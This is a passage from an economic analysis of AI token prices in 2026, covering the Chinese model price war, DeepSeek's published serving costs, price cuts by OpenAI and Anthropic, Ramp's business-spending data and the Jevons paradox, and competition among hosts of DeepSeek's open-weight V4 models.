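Other companies followed within weeks. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99%. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026) gives the cut as "up to" 99%, so some of the model's prices probably fell less. Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3. Alibaba halved the price of Qwen3.7-Max, but only as a promotion for a midyear shopping festival. ByteDance kept the price of its standard video model the same and released a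 smaller version at half the price.

Bank of America's analysts, whom Jiang quotes, saw little difference in capability between the leading Chinese models. That makes it easy for customers to switch, and a company that doesn't match a rival's price cut can lose them quickly.

### One day of DeepSeek's costs

The best public evidence on what these tokens cost comes from DeepSeek itself. In early 2025 DeepSeek published its figures for serving V3 and R1, its main models at the time, over the 24 hours to noon on February 28. It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, which gives

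226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 for the day.

It then worked out what it would have earned if every token had sold at R1's prices, the higher of the two.

| | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Fresh input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 |

The theoretical profit is about $475,000, or 545% of the cost, a figure DeepSeek called a "cost profit margin". Companies usually state margins as a share of revenue, and on that basis the margin is about 85%.

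The same disclosure shows what each kind of token cost. DeepSeek ran separate servers for reading prompts and writing answers. A reading server processed about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, and a writing server produced about 14,800. At $16 an hour per server, that works out to 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. Multiplying those costs by the day's tokens gives almost exactly $87,072, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

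LMSYS, an outside research group, reported in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) that it ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100 chips with open-source software and nearly matched the throughput DeepSeek had reported. It put its cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for V3. The throughput and cost together imply a rent of about $2 per chip per hour, the same as DeepSeek assumed, so the result supports DeepSeek's claims about speed but doesn't test the rent.

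Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) welcomed DeepSeek's openness but stressed that the day's profit was only potential. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the app and website were free, and users got a discount at night.

DeepSeek charged roughly half as much for V3 as for R1. If every token had sold at half of R1's prices, the day's revenue would have been about $281,000. DeepSeek would then have covered its chip rent if customers paid for at least 31% of the tokens, measured by value. It didn't publish the share they paid for. Because its free app is popular, that share could be above or below 31%, so the disclosure is consistent with either a healthy profit or a loss on serving.

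The calculation also covers only the chips, leaving out staff, research and training. At the cost DeepSeek calculated, the chips come to about $32 million a year, while a hypothetical 200 employees at $200,000 each would cost $40 million. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, as The Decoder also reported, and counted only the hours they spent answering users. If it had counted its peak of 278 servers all day, the cost would have been 23% higher.

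### Why the prices could go so low

Much of the saving comes from the design of the models. DeepSeek uses a "mixture of experts", in which each layer holds many small "expert" networks and the model picks a few for each token. V3 and R1 used 8 of 256 experts per layer. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion (3%) are active for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page by Doubleword, which hosts the model. The amount of calculation depends mostly on the number of active parameters, so a very large model can run for about the cost of a much smaller one.

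But the chips still have to hold all the experts in memory, and they work efficiently only when each expert has many tokens to process at once. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 320 tokens gives each expert only ten on average. DeepSeek spread the experts over as many as 144 chips and processed very large batches, which requires a lot of traffic. Sellers of such models therefore have an extra reason to cut prices, since new customers can make it cheaper to serve existing ones.

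Caching is the other large technical saving. DeepSeek has stored processed text on disk and reused it since August 2024, when it announced that this would cut prices by another order of magnitude. In the 2025 figures, 56% of input tokens came from the cache. By June 2026, a cached input token on V4-Pro cost 1/120 as much as a fresh one, compared with 1/10 on GPT-5.5.

An unnamed technician told Global Times, a state-affiliated newspaper, that V4 needed only 27% of the computing power of the previous generation, and attributed much of the fall in costs to better caching and tuning for Chinese-made chips. The paper doesn't give the basis for the 27%. An unnamed industry insider told it that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity. That is hard to believe for output tokens. V4-Pro's output price in June 2026 was 87 cents per million tokens, while running costs on DeepSeek's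 2025 system came to about 3 cents per million, if they are about a tenth of total costs, as in Epoch AI's figures for a typical data center. The claim could be closer to the truth for cached input, which was priced at less than half a cent per million tokens.

Low overheads and patient owners also help keep prices low. DeepSeek described itself in 2025 as a tiny team, and The Decoder notes that in May 2026 the company was only starting its first funding round and faced far less pressure to earn revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its larger Chinese rivals can draw on income from other businesses, such as advertising at ByteDance, games at Tencent and online shopping at Alibaba. Alibaba and Tencent also sell cloud services, so customers who come for cheap tokens may go on to rent storage and databases. It is hard to tell from outside how much these companies lose on tokens, if anything.

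The Chinese state also supports the industry through "East Data, West Computing", a national program to place data centers in western provinces, where power is cheap. IDC, a market research firm, puts electricity prices for data centers in these provinces at a third to a fifth of those in the United States and Europe. It credits this cheap power for Chinese models' low token prices, which it says are a sixth to a tenth of foreign ones.

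Cheap power can't explain a gap that large. In Epoch AI's figures, operating costs make up about 11% of the yearly cost of a data center. Even if all of that were electricity, paying a fifth of the price would save less than 9% of the yearly cost. Cheap power matters more for a seller with idle chips, whose marginal cost is mostly electricity.

Subsidies for chips and buildings could have a larger effect, since those are the main costs. Digital Trends cites industry experts who say that state support for computing and energy makes it easier for companies to operate with little or no profit, but it gives no amount for that support. US export controls have the opposite effect because they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

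### Warnings against "involution"

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution" (*neijuan*), a contest in which everyone tries harder or charges less and nobody ends up better off. Digital Trends reports that officials publicly warned technology companies against it while the government kept subsidizing their computing. The article names no agency and mentions no fine or order that followed.

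China's Price Law already forbids companies to sell below cost to drive out competitors. To apply it here, a regulator would have to decide what a token costs, which depends on the expenses counted. DeepSeek's figures put chip rent alone at 30 cents per million output tokens in 2025. Adding a share of staff and training costs could raise that several times over, so a price of 87 cents might be above or below cost. This may be one reason officials have warned companies but not punished them.

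### Prices rise and split

The average price of AI tokens in China rose in 2026 despite the price war. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, put it at 6.8 yuan per million tokens in the second half of 2025 and 13.46 yuan in 2026, after adjusting for differences in how companies bill. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) adds that daily use reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times December's level.

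Prices and use rose together, which suggests strong demand. If official pressure had pushed prices up, use should have grown more slowly. Zhipu and Moonshot AI, two of the best-regarded Chinese developers, were able to raise the prices of their best models. Strong demand also fits the shortage of AI servers in parts of China by September.

However, the CAICT average can't be what customers typically pay. At 13.46 yuan per million, 500 trillion tokens a day would cost about 6.7 billion yuan, or roughly $370 billion a year, far more than Chinese AI companies could be earning. Companies such as ByteDance also use a great many tokens in their own apps without selling them. The average probably counts each model on sale once, regardless of use, so it could double when developers launch expensive new models, even if most tokens used stay cheap. The average list price in Zhu's panel also rose, though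 only slightly.

Chinese model prices have diverged. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at about half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to press reports that Global Times cites. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so K3.1 Pro should cost around $2. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, costs 15 cents. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives its off-peak input price as 1 yuan, the same as DeepSeek charged for V2, a far weaker model, when the price war started in May 2024.

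### Did DeepSeek charge more at peak hours?

DeepSeek raised its prices in August. Digital Trends had reported weeks earlier that the company had dropped a plan to charge more during busy periods, but in a change log (*更新日志*) notice dated August 13, DeepSeek announced that peak-hour pricing would start on August 17. Off-peak rates would be half the peak rates, which the company said would help it allocate its resources better.

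In early June, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed one price for V4-Pro at all hours. By September 8, the page listed peak and off-peak rates, both above the "permanent" price from May.

The last column below shows the price of a job that uses a million tokens, of which 90% are cached input, 6% fresh input and 4% output. This mix is close to that of the software-repair tasks described earlier.

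| V4-Pro | Cached input, per million | Fresh input, per million | Output, per million | Sample job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, at launch | $0.0145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $0.26 |
| From late May | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.06 |
| September, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.14 |
| September, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $0.28 |

In September, the sample job cost slightly more at peak hours than it had at launch, so the 75% cut had disappeared for agents working in the Chinese daytime. Most press coverage of V4-Pro's price dates from May and would lead readers to think the model cost about a quarter of its actual price. It was still cheap by American standards, since the same job cost $1.95 at GPT-5.5's May prices.

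Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday, or about a fifth of the week. Customers in the United States are mostly asleep or off work then, so they usually get the lower rate. The schedule suggests that DeepSeek's chips were full during Chinese office hours and had room at other times, since a company with spare chips all day would have little reason to double its price for part of it.

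### October 2026: price per task

On October 17 DeepSeek released an improved V4.1 Flash without changing its price. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that DeepSeek promoted the model on performance, citing internal tests in which it beat leading OpenAI and Anthropic models at software development and workflow automation. Moonshot also emphasized performance for K3.1 Pro, reporting a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

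For agents, which use many tokens on each job, the price per task matters more than the price per token. The Decoder reported that two American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were both 30% to 90% more expensive to use than the models they replaced, even though GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than its predecessor.

Moonshot's figures show nearly equal success rates for K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, so each completed task would cost about half as much with K3.1 Pro if both models used the same number of tokens per attempt. If K3.1 Pro used twice as many, that advantage would disappear. A buyer would also need to know how many tokens each model used, because Moonshot's score counts only successes.

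A shortage of chips gives sellers another reason to compete by using fewer tokens per job. Cutting the token price brings in more requests, which doesn't help a company whose chips are already fully used. A model that does the same job with fewer tokens lowers the customer's bill and frees chips for other customers. DeepSeek had planned something similar in September. It told customers that V4.1 Flash beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and completion time, and that it would serve all V4-Pro requests with V4.1 Flash. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing power, DeepSeek dropped the plan before it took effect.

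Low prices seem to have won users, at least among developers who can easily switch. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many companies' models, Chinese models received about 48% of requests in the week of October 5 to 11, according to the Dong-A Ilbo, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. But price was not the only factor, since Zhipu had raised its prices and still had 13.4% of requests, and its traffic more than doubled in a week.

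OpenRouter is also a very small part of the market. In the first week of June, its users sent Chinese models about 2 trillion tokens a day, or 0.4% of the daily use that CAICT estimated for that month.

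## The 2026 price cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic, and how buyers responded

The price cuts began in July 2026, though earlier that year American AI had looked likely to get more expensive. In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* quoted May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, predicting that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices once they went public. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at double the launch price of GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI Doubles the Price, Cuts Own Costs 35x*.

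### The cuts

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, Terra in the middle, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On July 30, three weeks after launch, it cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and Terra's by 20%, to $2 and $12. Sol's price stayed the same.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency. Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and its experiments raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. If those gains are separate, they lower costs by about 30% together, far less than the 80% cut in Luna's price. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, but it presumably knew about most of those when it set Luna's launch price. So OpenAI either had a wide margin at the launch price or has a thin one now.

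Competition probably explains much of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September that Luna now cost less than some of those models (Roytburg, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, 2026).

Anthropic mostly offered better models at the same or lower prices. In late July it released Claude Opus 5 at the price of Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat's *AI price wars*. It announced price cuts in August. In September it "significantly reduced" prices for Opus 5.5 and for Fable 5.1, its most expensive line, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Opus 5.5 was new that month, so its reduction is probably relative to the previous Opus model. OpenAI also halved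 the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September.

Some of the cuts don't appear in list prices. Businesses have told Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, that large customers have the stronger bargaining position in contract talks and that the AI companies offer them discounts.

### What Ramp's data cover

Most of the evidence on how buyers responded comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Its AI Index covered more than 70,000 US businesses in June and more than 85,000 by late October. Ramp reads the line items on receipts and invoices, so it records what firms paid rather than what they recalled in a survey.

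The token counts and prices come from a smaller group of firms that use a Ramp product to track AI bills. Ramp says this group does not represent all the AI spending on its platform, though the trends are similar. Ramp's customers in general are larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American business. The index also misses free tools and personal accounts.

Ramp has competing interests. It shares many investors with Anthropic, as Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) points out, but it also sells software for controlling AI costs, which is easier to sell when companies worry about their AI bills.

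Ramp also revises its figures after publication. It first put July spending at the top 1% of AI-buying firms at $7,400 per employee, then at $7,976 as late transactions came in, and then at $9,873 after it added more AI vendors. Freedom Bunker describes a fall to $7,205 in August and a 42% rebound to $10,199 in October, but that August figure predates the added vendors. The revised August figure is $8,568, which makes the rise 19%.

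### Why the effective price fell

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March, the highest of the year, to $0.68 in early September. Ramp's November report gives a further fall of 21% in a month, but not from $0.68. Ramp's dashboard shows $0.76 for the week ending September 25 and $0.56 for the week ending October 23, so either the price rose during September or Ramp revised the series. The price fell about 51% from March to late October.

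Starting from March also makes the decline look larger. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* gives an average of $0.72 for April, and measured from that figure there would be almost no decline by early September. A 37% drop from March to April seems unlikely, so Ramp probably calculated the two figures differently.

Part of the decline came before the cuts. Roytburg reports that between August 1 and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to $0.48, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to $0.90. That implies prices of about $0.77 and $1.15 on August 1, for an average of $0.95 to $1. So 15 to 20 cents of the 47-cent fall since March had happened by then, while OpenAI's list prices were rising. That part must have come from buyers using cheaper models, from caching, or from private discounts.

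The average price fell the remaining 27 to 32 cents in about five weeks. Kharazian attributes the fall to both price cuts and customers "trading down" to simpler models. Frontier models dropped from 53% to 45% of tokens in those weeks. According to Ramp, premium models made up 45.8% of tokens and 55.9% of the cost in April, so a premium token cost about 1.5 times as much as other tokens on average. At that ratio, the shift away from frontier models would lower the average price by only about 3%. Even if frontier tokens cost five times as much as the others, the shift would lower it by about 10%, compared with the actual fall of around 30%.

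By this rough estimate, price cuts explain about half of the fall from March to September, and buyers' choices explain most of the rest. The estimate leaves out some switches to cheaper models, such as from Terra to Luna or from Anthropic to OpenAI.

Price cuts were more clearly the main cause in October. Frontier models' share of spending rose that month from 67.7% to 69.5%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), so a shift to simpler models can't explain the 21% fall. OpenAI's effective price fell 42% from late September to late October, which is consistent with its halving of GPT-6 prices, while Anthropic's fell 16%.

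Businesses paid $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, compared with a list price of $3. Ramp attributes the gap to caching. As agents do more of the work, a larger share of tokens is cached, so the average price falls even if no seller cuts its prices.

Buyers had good reason to trade down to cheaper models. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% at a total cost of $33.27, and that Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33 before the 80% price cut. Some buyers also chose not to pay for the best model. Fable 5, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls the best model on the market, made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought in the month after its release.

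Companies also limited AI use. Some now make a mid-tier model the default for all staff. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use after employees ran throwaway tasks to climb it, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Few of these buyers switched to Chinese or open-weight models. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used the platforms that offer them, so the fall in American prices mostly reflects American companies' own cheaper models.

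### The Jevons paradox

Whether lower prices hurt the sellers depends on how much more customers buy. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. AI investors make the same argument about tokens, and hope that customers will buy enough more of them to make up for each price cut.

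Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens at $1 per million, spending $100, and the price then falls 20% to $0.80. If the firm now buys 125 million tokens, it still spends $100. If it buys 150 million, it spends $120, and if it buys 110 million, it spends $88. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in quantity for each 1% fall in price. Calculated with logarithms, which suit large changes, the elasticity is 1.8 in the $120 case and 0.4 in the $88 case. A price cut raises spending when elasticity is above 1, leaves it unchanged when elasticity is 1, and lowers it when elasticity is below 1.

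Spending passed this test easily until mid-2026. Among firms that Ramp tracked from January 2025 to April 2026, token use grew 11-fold and spending 6-fold, so the price per token fell about 46%. That gives an apparent elasticity of almost 4, but the true figure was probably much lower. Models also improved and coding agents spread in those months, which would have raised demand even if prices had not fallen.

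Other evidence for the paradox from that period is weaker than it looks. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing an index from the firm Silicon Data. But Park's *Three Labs Cut Frontier Prices in 72 Hours* gives that index in dollars per million tokens. If the index tracks the average price customers pay per token, its doubling means that they moved to more expensive models, and it doesn't measure their total spending.

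In November Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said that "Jevons paradox broke" over the previous two months. The table shows Ramp's monthly and weekly figures side by side. The price changes in the last two rows come from dividing spending by tokens.

| Period | Spending | Tokens | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, against June | +42% | | |
| August and September together | +1.5% | Up | Down |
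| October, against September | +1.65% | Up | -21% |
| Week to October 23, against week to September 25 | +8.9% | +37% | -21% |
| Week to November 15, against a month earlier | +12% | +27% | -12% |

From August to October, businesses used many more tokens but paid almost the same total. Their apparent elasticity fell from almost 4 to close to 1. Glyman overstates the change by describing it as a break. Customers still responded to lower prices, although total spending had stopped growing quickly.

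Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) reports a more extreme result from OpenRouter, with flat spending and elasticity approaching zero. At zero elasticity, spending should fall as fast as the price, so flat spending fits only if something else, such as new customers, was raising demand at the same time. OpenRouter also handles only around 2% of the world's AI use, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026).

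Glyman's explanation is that models are now good enough for much of the work businesses want done, so a smarter one adds little. Ramp's economists found evidence that people's working hours also limit demand. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card spending. Agents working on their own around the clock would keep up their token use at weekends. If people start and check most of the work, the number of people and their working hours limit how many tokens a business can use, however cheap they are.

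Demand for chips could have kept growing while the sellers' revenue from these customers stalled. Revenue depends on the price and number of tokens sold, while chip demand depends on the number of tokens and how efficiently chips produce them. Token use rose by more than a quarter in a month in both weekly readings, and efficiency is unlikely to improve that fast. The rise in rents up to October also suggests that chip demand grew. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) makes a similar distinction and leaves open whether the extra use will bring in enough revenue to pay for the data centers.

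### Two or three months prove little

The slowdown looks much milder with July included. Spending rose 42% in July and 1.5% over the next two months, an average of about 13% a month, or more than fourfold a year. July's jump may have included purchases that companies would otherwise have made in August and September. Companies also need time to find new uses for cheap tokens, and many set their budgets once a year, so their response could be much larger over a year than over a few weeks.

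In September, Ramp said that summer holidays might explain part of August's decline in spending at the heaviest-spending firms. A month later, in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian ruled this out because token use had risen over the same period. However, holidays could still have slowed the growth in token use that would otherwise have offset the lower prices.

Spending was up 12% in the mid-November reading, the best sign that growth may be returning, but figures for a single week are noisy. The weekly figures show OpenAI's share of token spending falling from 44% in late September to 35% in late October, but the monthly report shows spending on OpenAI growing faster in October than spending on Anthropic. Glyman said the break "may not be permanent".

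As of early December, Ramp's latest monthly figures were for October. The December figures will be a better test because they will cover a longer period of low prices, but Ramp has seen AI spending dip around November and December before, so a small dip would be weak evidence. If prices keep falling and spending is still flat in early 2027, the case against the paradox will be much stronger.

### Who gained

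About 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, so if discounts were similar across customers, that 1% also got about 80% of the savings from the price cuts. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Among firms that pay for AI, those in the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee in October and those in the top 10% spent $801. The median firm spent $16.32, up $0.93 from September.

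Some of the heaviest buyers resell what they buy. In 2025 two coding tools, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualized revenue, according to a VentureBeat report that Freedom Bunker cites. Part of the savings may therefore have reached smaller companies through cheaper or better software, and Ramp's concentration figures would not show this.

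Lower prices haven't noticeably widened business use. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay for AI rose 12 percentage points in the year to September, or about one point a month. It rose 0.4 points in August, 0.6 in September (to 55.9%) and one point in October (to 56.8%), so adoption grew no faster than before the cuts. In September, though, it rose more than average in construction (1.9 points) and retail (1.6 points), where fewer firms use AI.

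In September 2025, Ramp put the share of businesses using AI at 45%, while the Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses of all kinds, put it at 8%, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Ramp argues that surveys undercount because firms may misread the questions, but its own customers are unusually quick to adopt technology, so the share for the whole economy probably lies between the two. The 8% figure predates the 2026 price cuts, so it can't show whether they brought in new users.

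The typical firm had little reason to respond to the cuts, because it doesn't buy tokens. In June Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put the median firm's AI spending at $11.38 per employee, about the price of one seat on a business subscription to ChatGPT or Claude. In July, using Luna and Terra began to consume less of an OpenAI subscriber's allowance, but OpenAI left its subscription prices unchanged, so a firm without a subscription would have paid the same for one in August as in June.

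Lower token prices might still lead firms that already buy tokens to use them for more kinds of work. Engineering teams made up 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Answering routine customer questions involves many requests and seldom needs the best model, so a price cut could make it affordable to use AI for this work.

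## DeepSeek V4 and the companies that host open-weight models

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 models under the MIT License, an open-source license that lets anyone use, change and resell them without paying DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore competes with other companies to sell its own models.

The main barrier to becoming a host is the chips. Storing V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters in 8 bits each takes about 1.6 terabytes of chip memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a host needs at least 20 of them, which in practice means three servers of eight chips. Renting those servers costs about $630,000 a year at August's rate of roughly $3 per chip per hour. The newer V4.1 Flash is much easier to host because it has 552 billion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*) and just fits on one of these servers.

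### Why identical models should sell near cost

Suppose hosts A, B and C can serve V4-Pro's output for $1.00, $1.10 and $2.00 per million tokens. They sell the same model, so customers who care only about price go to the cheapest. A can win them all by charging just under $1.10, because B would lose money at that price. A's margin is then about 10% of its cost, even if customers would have paid $5. If B closes, A can charge just under $2.00, almost twice its cost. A's price depends on its nearest rival's costs, and the more hosts there are with similar costs, the closer the price gets to cost.

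*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) presents a buying platform designed around this logic. Each seller bids its cost of answering one of the buyer's questions. The platform scores the answers, drops sellers that fall below the buyer's quality threshold, sends most questions to the lowest remaining bidder and pays it roughly the second-lowest bid. A seller's bid affects whether it wins but not what it earns, so it has no reason to bid above its cost. Over many questions, the price settles at the second-lowest cost among sellers that meet the threshold.

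A simulation covered 70,000 questions on each of two tests. On GPQA, two of the four sellers met the threshold. Their costs were similar, and the winner earned 10% above its cost. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the nine sellers met the threshold, but the winner's rivals cost much more to run, and the winner earned 71% above its cost.

These profits are simulated. Each seller ran a different small model, and there were no cost data, so the study estimated each model's cost by dividing its average list price by 1.25. Since every seller got the same divisor, it largely cancels out of the margins, and the 10% and 71% mostly reflect how much the list prices and answer lengths of a few small models differed. A different divisor would change the comparison with current prices, in which the platform's price was 12% below the winner's list price on GPQA and 37% above it on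 GSM8K.

Companies that host V4-Pro run the same model weights, so a quality threshold should exclude few of them. Their market should resemble the GPQA case, with small margins, as Gundlach and colleagues also expected.

### Eight hosts of V4-Pro

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that sell them, tracks eight hosts of the August version of V4-Pro, including DeepSeek. The figures below are its data from November 16, as republished in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Benchmarks* (2026) by DeepInfra, one of the eight hosts. Prices are per million tokens, and DeepSeek's are its peak rates.

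| Host | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Tokens per second | Seconds until the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 94 | 53 |
| Novita | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 78 | 59 |
| Nebius | $1.32 | $0.040 | $3.96 | 94 | 45 |
| DigitalOcean | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 140 | 32 |
| SiliconFlow | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 41 | 74 |
| Baseten | $1.32 | $0.132 | $3.96 | 114 | 44 |
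| GMI | $1.056 | $0.035 | $3.168 | 73 | 53 |
| DeepInfra | $1.30 | $0.10 | $2.60 | 65 | 67 |

Six of the eight hosts match each other's prices exactly for fresh input and for output, even though DigitalOcean generates text more than three times as fast as SiliconFlow. Faster output usually costs the host more, because a chip that works on more requests at once produces more tokens an hour but makes each customer wait longer. SiliconFlow therefore probably has lower costs than DigitalOcean and a higher margin at the same price. But DigitalOcean also failed 3.1% of requests, the highest rate of the eight, while Novita, GMI and DeepInfra failed none.

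Differences in caching between hosts affect the cost of a task more than differences in list price do. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the average task in its test suite costs $1.77 on DeepSeek's own service. On Nebius, the most expensive host, it costs $13.43, or 7.6 times as much, although Nebius's list prices are the same as DeepSeek's or slightly lower. DeepSeek's cache recognized 99.1% of reusable input, compared with 54.9% for Nebius's, and reusable input that the cache misses costs $1.32 per million tokens instead of 4 cents.

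Those two bills imply that an average task uses about 21 million input tokens and 0.16 million output tokens. The same task would cost about $2.90 at DeepInfra, which recommends itself on cost because its output price is the lowest, but its cached input costs more than twice as much as DeepSeek's. Nebius's trouble may have been temporary, since Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives it another measurement of $1.85 a task, which would need a cache hit rate of about 98.5%.

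Hosts that advertise the same model can also differ in how much they compress it. A host that stores each parameter in fewer bits needs less memory and can serve more customers per chip, but the answers may get worse. DeepInfra serves V4-Pro in 8 bits, which may involve no loss, since DeepSeek released V3 in 8 bits.

Some customers also care where their data go. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own service sends prompts to a company subject to Chinese law, while DigitalOcean and Baseten are American companies. A bank or hospital that can't send data to China might pay an American host more for the same tokens, and rivals in China can't win that customer by cutting prices.

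### Do hosts follow DeepSeek's price?

DeepSeek's price changed much more in 2026 than its rivals' prices did. In June, *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, by the anonymous price tracker tokenmonopoly, listed 15 hosts of V4-Pro, and DeepSeek charged less than the other 14. The table shows what a month's work would have cost in June and in November at the hosts on both months' lists, assuming 150 million input tokens, 30 million output tokens and no caching.

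| Host | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $91 | $317 at peak, $158 off-peak |
| DeepInfra | $273 | $273 |
| GMI | $292 | $253 |
| DigitalOcean | $311 | $317 |
| SiliconFlow | $334 | $317 |
| Novita | $336 | $317 |

In June, weeks after DeepSeek made its 75% price cut permanent, every other host in the table charged roughly three times DeepSeek's price or more for this work. Baidu, the cheapest rival on the full list, charged about 1.8 times as much. Either the rivals couldn't serve V4-Pro at DeepSeek's price, or they had enough customers who wouldn't use DeepSeek. After DeepSeek raised its prices in August, three of the five rivals charged exactly its peak rate. Companies with different chips and leases wouldn't have costs that match to the cent, so these hosts probably use DeepSeek's list price as a reference rather than pricing at marginal cost as in the textbook model.

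The rivals' prices also hardly responded to chip rents, which rose for most of the time between June and November. None of the five raised its price by more than 2%. Better software, older leases, thinner margins or investors' money could explain this. DeepInfra, for example, recently raised $107 million from investors.

Hosts compete more on discounts for customers who can wait. DeepInfra takes 20% off requests that can wait up to ten minutes for a free chip, and rejects them without charge if none becomes available. Doubleword charges the common $1.32 and $3.96 for immediate answers and half that for jobs it has up to 24 hours to finish.

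Other hosts undercut DeepSeek on its smaller models. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) tracks prices on OpenRouter, where the input price of V4.1 Flash was $0.02 in mid-November, $0.15 on November 22, $0.03 on November 24 and $0.15 again on November 26. DeepSeek's own off-peak rate is $0.15. Cheaper hosts probably appeared on OpenRouter and then left or ended promotions, though the site attributes all of these changes to DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* notes that other hosts have undercut DeepSeek before.

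DeepInfra says that Alibaba charges more than three times as much as DeepInfra does for Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters. The price difference would make sense if prices depend on how many companies can host a model. A company with one idle server can start selling V4.1 Flash almost immediately, and a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B runs on a single chip, but V4-Pro needs three servers and enough customers to keep them busy.

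### How much are open-weight models used?

Published measures of the use of open-weight models range from 3.6% to 69%. Much of the recent evidence comes from Vercel, a web-hosting company whose AI Gateway routes requests from customers' applications to models from many companies.

| Measure | Period | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, tokens | 2026 | 69.1% |
| Vercel, tokens | August 2026 | More than half |
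| Vercel, tokens | July 2026 | 36% |
| Vercel, spending at list prices | July 2026 | 8.6% |
| Vercel, enterprise customers using at least one | June 2026 | About 1 in 8 |
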